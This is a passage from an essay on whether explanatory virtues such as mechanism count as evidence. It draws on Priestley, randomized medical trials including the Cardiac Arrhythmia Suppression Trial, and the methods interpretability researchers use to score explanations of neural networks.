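Lange (2023) discusses a real example from the history of electricity in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*. An experiment by Benjamin Franklin suggested that a charged, hollow conductor exerts no electric force on a charged body inside it. In Newton's theory, a uniform hollow sphere likewise exerts no net gravitational pull on anything inside it, because gravity weakens with the square of the distance. In 1767 Joseph Priestley inferred that electric force weakens in the same way.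 An inverse-square law for electricity would entail Franklin's result and gain some support from that alone. But Priestley also relied on how the matching fact about gravity is explained, and there were no statistics on kinds of force that would have made this unnecessary.

If Lange is right, the value of mechanism as evidence varies by field, depending on how often researchers there have found mechanisms behind similar facts. If a new disease closely resembles many others, all caused by microbes, a doctor has good reason to suspect a microbe. Lange says the same about simplicity. It may be a good sign in physics, but Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, warned that it often misleads in biology, where natural selection has to build on whatever is already there.

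The relevant record for the sealed box is what people have found in similar boxes. After 144 correct answers, the wheel had a probability of 0.5, the lookup table 0.3 and other mechanisms 0.2. Suppose the other mechanisms all have moving parts, as the wheel does, and the table has none. The probability that this box has moving parts is then 0.7. The buyer opens several boxes from the same factory and finds moving parts in every one, which raises the probability for this box to 0.91. The wheel's probability rises to 0.65 and that of the other mechanisms to 0.26, while the table's falls to 0.09.

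Every hypothesis of the right kind gets this credit, so the wheel is still two and a half times as probable as all the other mechanisms with moving parts combined, as it was before the buyer opened the other boxes. The wheel is also still less probable than the addition rule it entails, because the conjunction argument holds whatever the record. The discovery counts against the table because the table is a different kind of explanation.

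Scientists' success in finding mechanisms also doesn't show that the mechanisms they propose are usually right. For example, cells do have a mechanism that puts amino acids in order, but it doesn't use the holes in RNA that Watson proposed. To support a particular proposal, we need to know how often similar proposals with similar evidence have turned out to be right.

Roche and Sober could accept all this and still say that explanation is nothing special. In their reply to Climenhaga, they note that any statement can become evidence for a hypothesis given the right background beliefs. For example, if we knew that E is true only if Joe belongs to a group with an especially high proportion of heavy smokers, learning E would make it more probable that he smoked.

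Lange replies that replacing E with any other statement in that example would have the same effect. In Priestley's case, the background belief that the two forces produce matching results for similar reasons is itself about explanation, and the inference disappears if we remove the reference to explanation. He finds such beliefs in the smoking case too. If Joe were an extraterrestrial from a distant galaxy, we could infer almost nothing about him from the survey, because we would expect the causes of his smoking to be quite different from ours.

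Lange goes further and argues that nobody could observe anything without some beliefs about explanation. On his view, someone who reports seeing a red apple is partly saying that an apple caused the report. This argument depends on a demanding theory of perception, which requires observers to be able to justify trusting their own eyes. Lange acknowledges that the theory seems to exclude infants and animals, but his account of Priestley doesn't need it. Neither argument restores mechanism as a general sign of truth, because any support a mechanism gives a hypothesis still has to come from what people have found in similar cases.

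### Worthy of belief without being more probable

*Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* accepts Roche and Sober's verdict on smoking but challenges the assumption that only probability matters. On a common view, the Lockean Thesis, we are justified in believing something if and only if our rational probability for it is above some threshold. The paper proposes instead that some explanatory virtues can make a hypothesis more worthy of belief without making it more probable.

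The paper starts from an example of Lara Buchak's. Someone has stolen your phone, and the only suspects are Jake and Barbara. You know nothing about them except that men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones. The probability that Jake did it is 10/11, or about 0.91, but Buchak thinks you shouldn't believe he did. Now suppose instead that men and women are equally likely to steal phones, but you learn that your phone contained proof that Jake had committed a crime. Suppose this also raises the probability that he stole it to 0.91. The paper argues that in this case you are justified in believing Jake did it, because his motive helps you understand the theft.

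Another possible reason is that Jake's motive is evidence about Jake, whereas the statistics are about men in general. Buchak also describes a version in which a witness who is right 90% of the time says that Jake took the phone. She thinks that you may believe the witness, even though you have no idea why Jake would have done it. So understanding can't be necessary for the difference between the first case and the others.

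The paper then turns to Hannes Leitgeb's view that belief requires a probability that stays high as we learn more, as long as what we learn doesn't conflict with what we already believe. If that view is right, something like McCain and Poston's resilience could help to justify belief. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 heavy smokers in a survey have lung cancer, and that a new and misleading sample adds 100 heavy smokers without it. Someone relying only on these frequencies will lower the estimate for the next heavy smoker from 0.6 to about 0.55. But knowing which chemicals in smoke damage the DNA of lung cells, and how badly, gives a separate reason to stay closer to 0.6. The paper therefore suggests that mechanism may be a "stabilising" virtue.

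But the mechanism makes the estimate for the next smoker more stable, and the mechanism itself still needs support. The paper concedes that the detailed account is in one respect less stable than the bare claim that smoking causes cancer. If one of the chemicals named in the detailed account turned out to be harmless, that account would be false, but the bare claim could still be true. To support the mechanism, the paper appeals to W. V. Quine's observation that we prefer to change as few of our beliefs as possible. We therefore tend to keep a hypothesis that supports many of our other estimates, because giving it up would mean revising them too.

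That is a good description of how scientists behave, but it doesn't show that the hypotheses they keep are true. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory, looked for another planet, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they looked for a planet even closer to the Sun. There wasn't one, and physicists eventually replaced Newton's theory with Einstein's.

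## How mechanisms are tested when rival accounts fit the same data

A proposed mechanism can usually be tested against more than the data it was meant to explain. Astronomers who proposed a planet to explain Mercury's orbit, for example, knew where to look for it, though they never found it. An account of the parts inside a system also implies what will happen if someone disturbs those parts or if conditions change, so two accounts that fit all the existing data may predict different results in a new experiment. Finding a way to interfere with one of the mechanisms often breaks the tie. There are exceptions, such as special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, which make the same predictions about every experiment.

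### Jamming the wheel

After the sealed box had given 144 correct answers, and with no other evidence, the probability was 0.5 that the wheel produced them, 0.3 that the lookup table did and 0.2 that some other mechanism did. Suppose the buyer now drills a small hole in the side and pushes in a rod to hold still anything that turns. If a wheel produces the answers, the rod will stop them with a probability of 0.95 rather than 1, because it might miss the wheel. If a table produces them, nothing inside needs to turn, so the rod will stop them only if it accidentally breaks something, which has a probability of 0.05.

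The buyer pushes in the rod, and the display goes blank. The odds of the wheel against the table were 5 to 3, and they become:

5/3 × 0.95/0.05 = 95/3

The wheel is now about 32 times as probable as the table because the test result was likely if there was a wheel and unlikely if there was a table. If the answers had kept coming, the odds of a wheel against a table would have fallen to 5 to 57, although the wheel would have been just as lovely an explanation.

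The test can't separate the wheel from the other mechanisms if the rod would stop their moving parts just as reliably. The probabilities are then about 0.70 for the wheel, 0.28 for the other mechanisms and 0.02 for the table. To tell the mechanisms apart, the buyer needs a disturbance that would affect a wheel differently, such as turning the moving part by exactly one position. Researchers who overwrite activations in a neural network also have to choose interventions that would affect the rival mechanisms differently.

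### Eliminating the rivals

Woodward thinks that science should choose between explanations by tests like these, and not by asking which explanation would be best. He calls this alternative to IBE "inference to the only explanation" and, following the philosopher Alexander Bird, sets it out in steps:

1. The phenomenon has some explanation.
2. A certain list contains every hypothesis that could explain it.
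3. Evidence, often together with established theory, rules out every hypothesis on the list except one.
4. We should therefore accept the one that remains.

Evidence can rule out a hypothesis by contradicting it or by making it very improbable. In Bayesian terms, scientists look for evidence that is probable if one hypothesis is true and improbable if any other is true. The evidence from the rod came close to ruling out the table hypothesis in this way.

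One of Woodward's examples is J. J. Thomson's finding that cathode rays carry negative charge and that electric and magnetic forces deflect them just as they would deflect negatively charged particles. Thomson wrote that he could "see no escape from the conclusion" that the rays consist of such particles. Igor Douven reads this as inference to the best explanation, but Woodward points out that Thomson's words suggest that he was ruling out alternatives. Another example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. A long series of experiments ruled out convection currents and other outside disturbances, which left collisions with molecules too small to see as the remaining explanation.

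The second step is the weak point, because the true explanation may not be on the list. Woodward answers that scientists can sometimes rule out a whole class of hypotheses without thinking of each one. In a randomized trial, for example, chance decides who gets the treatment, so a common cause, even one nobody has thought of, is unlikely to explain why treated patients do better. He also limits what a theory has to get right. Newton's theory of gravity only has to be right where gravity is fairly weak and things move much more slowly than light. General relativity makes nearly the same predictions there, so it doesn't count as a rival that Newton's followers failed to eliminate.

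This answer works well for randomized trials. It is less reassuring about the parts inside a system, since researchers often cannot list every arrangement that could produce the same behavior. The buyer of the box had to assign a probability of 0.2 to "other mechanisms" without knowing what they were.

John Norton reached a similar view after looking for a feature of good explanations that earns them support. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), he reports that he never found one. In one famous case after another, a theory's support came from the weaknesses of its competitors. One way a competitor can fail is by contradicting the evidence. Darwin thought the webbed feet of upland geese contradicted the idea that a creator had made each species separately. These geese rarely go near water, so a creator would have had no reason to give them webbed feet, but they could have inherited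 them from ancestors that swam.

A competitor can also have what Norton calls an "evidential debt", meaning that it needs further assumptions that nobody has evidence for. Hugo von Seeliger tried to explain Mercury's orbit within Newton's theory by proposing that the planet was pulled by the thinly spread matter that causes the zodiacal light, a faint glow in the sky. Nobody could show that there was enough of this matter, while Einstein's theory explained the orbit without any special assumption. If astronomers had found enough of it, Seeliger's explanation would have been acceptable, and the elegance of Einstein's theory would not have counted against it.

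When one theory has beaten its known competitors, scientists still have to assume that no unknown theory would do better. Norton considers this assumption the most fragile part of the inference and notes that scientists often leave it unstated. Thomson's main competitors thought cathode rays were waves in the ether. He won the argument, but quantum theory soon gave electrons some of the properties of waves.

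Neither philosopher counts a mechanism as evidence for the hypothesis that proposes it. Woodward gives the example of people whose headaches tend to go away after they take aspirin. One hypothesis is that aspirin relieves headaches, and another is that it does so by a particular mechanism, M. If the second hypothesis is true, it explains more. But the headaches would go away whether aspirin worked by M or in some other way, so this is no evidence for M. Woodward compares the second hypothesis to a very precise forecasting rule, which would be valuable if it were accurate, though nobody would take its value as a reason to think it is accurate.

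Woodward counts explanatory promise as a reason to test a hypothesis, and mechanisms have the further advantage that describing one makes testing easier. The buyer knew from the wheel account what to jam and what should happen next, so the test with the rod could support or refute that account. It could do neither for the rule that the box adds and takes the remainder, because that rule implies nothing about rods.

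### Correlation and mechanism in medicine

Some philosophers of medicine give mechanisms a larger role. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed what is now called the Russo–Williamson thesis. As Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, puts it, anyone who wants to establish that one thing causes another normally has to establish two things:

- The supposed cause and effect are correlated, even after we allow for confounders. A confounder is a factor connected with both, such as a common cause.
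- Some mechanism links the cause to the effect and can account for the correlation.

The word "normally" allows for exceptions. For example, a doctor's failure to treat a patient can cause a blood clot, but no physical process connects the failure to the clot, because the treatment never happened.

This is a claim about evidence, unlike Lipton's claim about loveliness. Under the thesis, merely describing a mechanism does not count as support. There must be evidence that some suitable mechanism exists, though not evidence of all its details. This evidence can come from laboratory experiments, scans, autopsies, animal studies, well-confirmed theories or other sources. The thesis could therefore be true even if Lipton was wrong to treat mechanism as a sign of truth.

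Williamson's main argument is that correlations have many possible explanations besides causation. A study may be too small, or researchers may have measured so many outcomes that one was bound to match by chance. Two things may also increase over the same period for unrelated reasons, as coeliac disease and HIV did. Researchers can adjust for the confounders they suspect, but they may not think of them all. Evidence about mechanisms helps them decide which confounders to look for and whether the supposed effect could be the cause.

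Two decisions by the International Agency for Research on Cancer illustrate this. The largest study of mobile phones and cancer found a correlation between the heaviest use and certain cancers, as did a large Swedish study. But the evidence for a mechanism was weak, so the agency judged that chance or bias was the most likely explanation. In 2002 the agency considered the evidence from human studies too limited to show that aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, itself causes cancer. When it looked again some years later, there was little new evidence from human studies, but the evidence about how the acid acts in the body had become strong, and the agency accepted that it causes cancer.

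Evidence that no mechanism exists can also outweigh the result of a trial. In 2001 Leonard Leibovici published a tongue-in-cheek randomized trial of prayer for patients with bloodstream infections. The patients had been in the hospital between 1990 and 1996, and the prayers took place in 2000, yet the prayer group had shorter stays. Hardly anyone would conclude that prayer works backward in time. Everything we know about causes makes the prior probability of that so low that, by Bayes' theorem, one surprising trial can't raise it very far.

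Williamson's argument conflicts with evidence-based medicine as doctors usually practice it, which ranks clinical trials at or near the top and evidence about mechanisms at the bottom, if at all. He thinks patients can die as a result. Some newborn babies have lungs too immature to supply the blood with enough oxygen, and doctors developed a machine that adds the oxygen outside the body. Early non-randomized studies suggested that it raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood well how it worked. Researchers still ran several randomized trials, and babies in the control groups died. Williamson agrees with the philosopher John Worrall that the trials were unnecessary. This is a strong case for taking mechanisms seriously, though such a large improvement would have been impressive even if doctors had known less about how the machine worked.

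In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, Howick (2011) replies that we don't need to reason from mechanisms when we have high-quality controlled studies. He has also argued that doctors accepted general anesthesia, aspirin for pain, and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease before anybody knew how they worked.

Williamson answers that trials can themselves show that a mechanism exists. If enough large, careful trials agree, and researchers can rule out chance, bias and other non-causal explanations, then causation is the only explanation left, and a cause must act through some mechanism. This inference to the only explanation protects the thesis from Howick's examples, but in these cases the mechanism adds no support of its own, because researchers infer it from the same trials that establish the cause. Williamson thinks such cases are rare and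 that researchers usually need other evidence about mechanisms.

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the thesis. Illari (2011) points out in *Mechanistic evidence* that "mechanistic evidence" can mean either a special type of evidence, such as laboratory work, or any evidence that bears on a mechanism. It is also unclear which mechanism the evidence should be about, and how much evidence is enough. She concludes that the strong versions of the thesis are false but that two weaker ones are worth defending. Williamson's reply to Howick relies on her first distinction, because a clinical trial can count as evidence of a mechanism under the second meaning. Each such concession makes the thesis easier to defend but reduces what it requires of researchers.

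### Smoking and lung cancer

Critics of the thesis often cite the discovery that smoking causes lung cancer. A researcher can use Roche and Sober's survey to estimate how likely a cancer patient is to have smoked without knowing whether smoking causes cancer. But a government that wants to prevent cancer needs to know what will happen if people stop smoking. If an inherited trait made people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, persuading them to quit might not prevent any cancers.

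In 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians considered and rejected the possibility that smoking and lung cancer had a common cause. It concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, and suggested educational campaigns and limits on smoking in public places. In 1976 Richard Doll and Richard Peto published the results of a 20-year study of male British doctors. The philosopher Donald Gillies thinks Doll and Peto were justified in treating the causal claim as established, although the mechanism was still only plausible.

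Gillies counts a mechanism as plausible only if general background knowledge supports it, but it need not have been tested directly. By 1976 scientists knew that cigarette smoke contains many chemicals and that some of them probably reach the lungs. Experiments had also shown that certain chemicals can start tumors. Gillies therefore proposes a weaker thesis that requires an established correlation but only a plausible mechanism.

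Alex Broadbent objects to the requirement more generally. He agrees that discovering a mechanism can help confirm a causal claim, but thinks researchers can confirm the claim thoroughly long before they discover the mechanism. Even if "smoking causes cancer" partly means that some mechanism connects the two, it doesn't follow that we have to identify the mechanism before accepting the claim.

Michael Wilde defends the thesis by distinguishing the evidence we need before we accept a causal claim from what we have established once we accept it. He agrees with Gillies that a plausible mechanism is enough for us to accept the claim. But if causes always work through mechanisms, then anyone who has established that smoking causes cancer has also established that some mechanism connects them. The original thesis is therefore true of what we have established, though too strict about the evidence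 we need.

Wilde offers this as one possible solution and doesn't claim to have shown that it is the best. It removes the contradiction, but the original thesis now can't help researchers decide whether smoking causes cancer, because they can apply it only after they have decided. The mechanism the thesis gives them is also completely unspecified.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A plausible mechanism can also mislead. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, in which the heart's main pumping chambers contract too early. Patients who have them are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors also knew that extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's electrical activity becomes chaotic and it stops pumping blood. They widely prescribed several drugs that suppress the extra beats, believing the drugs would prevent deaths.

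The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this belief. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients began by trying one or more of three drugs. In 1,727 of them a drug suppressed the extra beats, and only these patients went on to the main part of the trial, where chance decided whether they received the drug or a placebo. The results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months were:

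| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia, and cardiac arrests that patients survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

The investigators stopped this part of the trial early. Journal Watch (1991) reported that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that researchers then tested the third drug, moricizine, and had to stop that trial too because of early deaths.

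The main part of the trial included only patients whose extra heartbeats a drug had already suppressed, so the first step of the proposed mechanism worked in all of them. Even so, patients on encainide or flecainide were two and a half times as likely to die as those on placebo.

Howick uses the trial to show that relying on mechanisms is dangerous in something as complicated as the human body. Williamson replies that such examples support the thesis, because it requires a correlation as well as a mechanism. Before the trial, nobody had shown that patients who took these drugs lived longer. He adds that the evidence for the mechanism was also rather weak in many of these examples.

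*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* (Leefmann, 2021) summarizes the philosopher Bennett Holman's different account of why doctors trusted the mechanism. Experts disagreed about the mechanism at the time. Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the idea that extra beats lead to sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed drugs to suppress them. But the drug companies and the US Food and Drug Administration organized a conference to decide what evidence the drugs would need for approval. The cardiologist who led it had support from several companies and, according to Holman, prevented critics from discussing their doubts. The agency then agreed to accept evidence that a drug suppressed extra beats as evidence that it worked, so the companies didn't have to show that it saved lives. The companies also promoted favorable research to doctors.

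If Holman is right, the case is a poor test of good evidence about mechanisms, because doctors had no such evidence for the step that mattered most. They had evidence that the drugs suppressed extra beats and that patients with extra beats were more likely to die, but not that suppressing the beats would keep patients alive. The beats might have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, or the drugs might have had other effects that were worse.

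The trial supports Howick in another way. The results gave doctors excellent evidence that the drugs were killing patients, but the final analysis in 1991 could not establish how. Williamson can reply that the trial showed that some harmful mechanism existed, but doctors didn't need to know what it was to stop the drugs.

### From one group of patients to another

The mechanism matters more when doctors have to decide whether the trial's result applies to other patients. A trial measures what a drug did to the people in it, and whether it will do the same to others depends on whether the relevant parts of their bodies work in the same way. Williamson argues that the thesis accounts for extrapolation, which is applying a result from one group to another, better than the usual practice of evidence-based medicine does.

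The sealed box has the same problem. Suppose the buyer has tried all 144 settings in a warm shop and now wants to use the box in the Arctic. If the box contains an oiled wheel, the cold might thicken the oil and jam the wheel, but a printed table would be unaffected. The correct answers all came from a warm room, so they can't show whether the box will work in the cold, and the buyer needs to know what is inside. A description of a wheel won't help unless there is evidence that the wheel exists, since a buyer who wrongly believes in it will worry about the wrong thing.

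Evidence about mechanisms can't remove all the uncertainty. To be sure that a drug works in the same way in a new group of patients, doctors might have to study those patients so thoroughly that they no longer needed the original trial. In practice they can concentrate on the steps where the new patients are likely to differ from those in the trial. If the liver breaks down a drug, for instance, they can check liver function in older patients first.

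Flecainide is a current example. The arrhythmia trial enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) accepts that the results justified a warning for heart attack survivors whose hearts pump weakly. But it argues that doctors went too far in applying the results to people with other conditions, such as heart muscle disease or stable coronary artery disease, without direct evidence that the drug harms them.

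Avoiding a drug that has killed patients may still be reasonable while nobody knows whether it is safe for others. If researchers found that flecainide is dangerous only in hearts scarred by a heart attack, doctors would have good reason to reconsider it for patients without such scars. If the drug harms any weakened heart, the wider caution would be right. The trial's death rates fit both explanations, and its investigators wrote in 1989 that they did not know whether the results applied to other patients.

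## How interpretability researchers score explanations of neural networks

Researchers can read and change every number in a neural network, whereas the investigators of the arrhythmia trial could not record what every cell in a patient's heart was doing. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls networks "completely closed and controlled systems" for this reason.

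Researchers already have a complete description of every network's mechanism in the record of its calculations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the full record for a given input the "straightforward explanation" of the network's output. It is accurate but far too long to help anyone understand the network, so researchers look for shorter descriptions. They disagree about which of these is right and have several tests for comparing them.

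| Test | What the researcher supplies | What the number measures | What a good score requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A phrase describing what a neuron responds to | Correlation between predicted and actual activity | Prediction only |
| Detection and fuzzing | The same kind of phrase | How well a language model uses it to pick out the texts or words that activate the neuron | Prediction only |
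| Faithfulness | A list of parts (a circuit) | Share of the network's performance that remains with all other parts switched off | The right parts, whatever they do |
| Completeness | The same list | Share that remains with only the listed parts switched off | The right parts, whatever they do |
| Minimality | The same list | How much each part contributes, or how short the list is | No idle parts |
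| Interchange intervention accuracy | An algorithm, with a place in the network for each step | Share of swaps after which algorithm and network give the same answer | Matching steps inside the network |

### Predicting activity from a description

In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced a way to score descriptions of single neurons. GPT-4 writes a short description of a neuron, such as "years between 2000 and 2003", based on texts that activate it. It then uses only the description to predict how active the neuron will be on each word of a set of texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step and about 0 if unrelated. OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model, and most of them scored poorly. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring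 descriptions capture only a correlation, so they might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 neuron descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's measure. On average, 64% of the words and phrases that fit a description activated the neuron, and only half of those that activated the neuron fit the description. OpenAI's score can miss such errors because it uses only ten texts for each neuron, five that activate it strongly and five chosen at random. For example, if a neuron responds to "2000" but not to "2001", and its description mentions both years, the mistake will rarely lower the score because the ten texts will rarely include "2001".

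Huang and colleagues also tested the descriptions by intervention. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, then giving them the activity they have on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons selected by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as random neurons did. Neurons whose measured activity closely tracked the relevant words changed it much more often, so the network did contain neurons with the right effects, but the descriptions were little help in finding them.

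Researchers now apply similar scores to the output of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. In detection scoring, a language model reads a description of a feature and judges which whole texts activate it. In fuzzing, it judges whether marked words within a text fit the description.

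A scorer can do well on fuzzing without reading the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website about such features. The site had cut the activating texts so that the strongest activity nearly always fell on the middle word. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle word is marked scored 0.979, where 0.5 is chance, while the language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, but a rule that only counts the marks, and so depends less on the reconstruction, scored 0.969.

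Descriptions still carry some information. When Chen instead cut texts at random points, one model's predictions correlated with the actual activity at 0.331 when the model saw the right descriptions and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled them.

Comparisons between methods are less reliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores for one small model. The type of autoencoder, which researchers often use these scores to compare, accounted for less than 7%. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that trained networks and networks with random weights got similar scores in many settings. A description may correctly predict when a feature of a random network is active, even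 though the network has learned nothing.

### Switching off the rest of the network

Circuit researchers try to find which parts of a network produce a given behavior. In the standard example, GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues attributed this to a circuit of 26 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Some of these heads copy names into the answer, and others make those heads less likely to copy "John", the name that appears twice.

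To test a circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it, usually by fixing each outside part at its average activity over many texts. They then measure how strongly the network still favors the right name. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the score as:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole network) − m(nothing)]

Here m is a measure of performance, such as the average margin by which the right name outscores the wrong one, and "nothing" means every part is switched off. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit switched off and everything else left on. Suppose the margin is 3 for the whole network, 0 for nothing, 2.7 for the circuit alone and 0.3 for everything except the circuit. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit would score 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

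Wang's group tested completeness more strictly, by removing the same parts from the circuit and from the whole network and checking that both changed in the same way. For minimality, they required that removing any part of the circuit make a large difference, at least after certain other parts had been removed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures minimality more simply, as the fraction of the network's connections that the circuit includes. It also compares each circuit with 100 random ones of the same size, to avoid crediting a circuit merely for being large.

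Faithfulness depends heavily on what replaces the activity of the missing parts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested Wang's circuit and measured a faithfulness of 0.956 when they replaced that activity with its average, but 0.644 when they used activity from a different sentence. A circuit can also score above 1. One automatically discovered circuit scored 1.486 because it favored the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does, which makes it better at the task but not a closer match to the network.

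Zhang and colleagues also found that circuits tend to fail to reproduce the network's mistakes. With average activity as the replacement, the circuits they tested for this task gave the same answer as the network on at least 97.3% of the sentences the network got right, but on at most 41.7% of those it got wrong. Wang's circuit matched 15.2% of the wrong answers. This barely affects overall faithfulness, because the network is rarely wrong. In one set of 26,000 sentences, it made only 225 mistakes, so a rule that always picks the right name would match more than 99% of its answers. Like the bare addition rule for the sealed box, such a rule predicts the answers well without describing how the network gets them.

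Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the missing errors by restoring 63 components, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence. This raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lost almost none of the correct answers. The errors were therefore not just noise, and they provided evidence about the mechanism that the correct answers did not. Williams and colleagues recommend studying this kind of breakdown because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways.

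A circuit that reproduces a network's full performance may still not be what the network normally relies on. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support by itself, and that other parts of the network may compensate when the circuit is removed. The paper therefore adds a score for how much removing the circuit reduces performance.

### An interchange intervention on addition

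A circuit may contain the right parts even if researchers have misunderstood what those parts do. To test their interpretation, researchers write down an algorithm, match its steps to parts of the network, and check whether changing a step has the same effect as changing the matching part. If the effects always correspond, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first adds x and y, stores the result at a certain place, and then adds z. The test has three steps:

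1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, which gives 6, and on 4, 5 and 6, which gives 15.
2. Work out what the algorithm would do if its intermediate sum came from the second run. That sum is 4 + 5 = 9, and adding the original z gives 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3 again, but overwrite the activations at the chosen place with those from the second run. If the hypothesis is right, the answer will be 12.

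This is an interchange intervention. An answer of 12 would rule out some alternatives, but these particular numbers can't show which two numbers the network added first. Each number in the second run is 3 higher than its counterpart in the first, so swapping in the sum of any two of them raises the answer by 6. A second run on 2, 4 and 8 would separate the hypotheses:

| What the chosen place holds | Answer after a swap from 4, 5, 6 | Answer after a swap from 2, 4, 8 |
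|---|---|---|
| x alone | 9 | 7 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 13 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 14 |

Geiger and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a match for every pair of inputs. Real networks rarely meet that standard, so researchers usually report the proportion of swaps that give the predicted answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this proportion, called interchange intervention accuracy, to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network.

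Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the test on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, without error. They could swap each number separately up to the fourth of its twelve layers, but only the total by the eleventh. In between, the hypothesis that the network adds x and y first fit better than the hypotheses for the other two orders, though not perfectly. It probably fit better because the network reads from left to right and can't use z when it processes y. Pîslar and colleagues ask how to interpret a score of, say, 70%, since the hypothesized algorithm could be mostly right or completely misleading.

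One hypothesis scored perfectly at every layer. It treats the whole addition as a single step, so it is right as long as the chosen activations contain all the information needed for the network's answer. Pîslar and colleagues call it trivial because it leaves the network a black box. Gijsbers's objection to detailed explanations applies here too, and choosing hypotheses by accuracy alone would favor the one that explains the least.

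Pîslar and colleagues therefore report a second number, strength, the share of inputs for which the hypothesis describes some intermediate step. They also let the algorithm differ between inputs. On a logic task, this raised the share of inputs they could explain with perfect accuracy from at most 50% to 75%. However, they assigned inputs to algorithms by looking at which swaps had worked, so some of the improvement may come from the extra flexibility.

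An interchange intervention is a much stricter test of an explanation than simulation, because it tests the steps between input and output. But passing it does not guarantee that the network runs the proposed algorithm, as Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*.

### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework

None of these scores settles how to trade accuracy against simplicity or usefulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory Virtues Framework (2025) tries to do this in two stages. An explanation must first be valid, which requires all of the following:

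- It is model-level, meaning that it is about the network itself and not, for example, the method for choosing words from its output.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it traces an unbroken chain of causes leading to the behavior.
- It is falsifiable, meaning that it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

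The second stage compares valid explanations by their virtues, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from several philosophical accounts of explanation. They measure accuracy and fruitfulness, an explanation's success on old and new data, by the probability it gives to those data. Simplicity can mean the number of entities in the explanation, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase this quantity:

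log(accuracy) − complexity

For example, suppose someone explains the sealed box's answers by a green wheel inside it. Deleting "green" makes the explanation simpler and leaves its accuracy unchanged, so the original explanation was easy to vary. But if the data are only the 144 answers, deleting the wheel and keeping the addition rule has the same effect, so this formula favors removing the mechanism.

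One way to prevent this is to include the results of interventions in the data, because the wheel then predicts things that the rule doesn't. Another is to require every explanation to describe a mechanism, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do, which excludes the bare rule from the start.

For Lipton, describing more of the mechanism makes an explanation lovelier, and loveliness is a guide to truth. In the framework, by contrast, an explanation needs a mechanism to be considered at all, but describing more of the mechanism doesn't make the explanation better. The straightforward explanation describes every step and is valid, yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge it poor because it is so complex and predicts nothing new. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations.

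They also rate four methods by how well each takes account of the conditions and virtues:

- Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and lets a typical member stand for each group. It gives simple, testable explanations but fails the requirement for a causal mechanism.
- Sparse autoencoders partly meet that requirement. Their explanations may be easy to vary, because researchers can keep adding features without a clear reason, and some features hardly affect the output.
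- Circuits that researchers test by causal abstraction meet it fully, but they do little to unify different behaviors or to reveal general laws.
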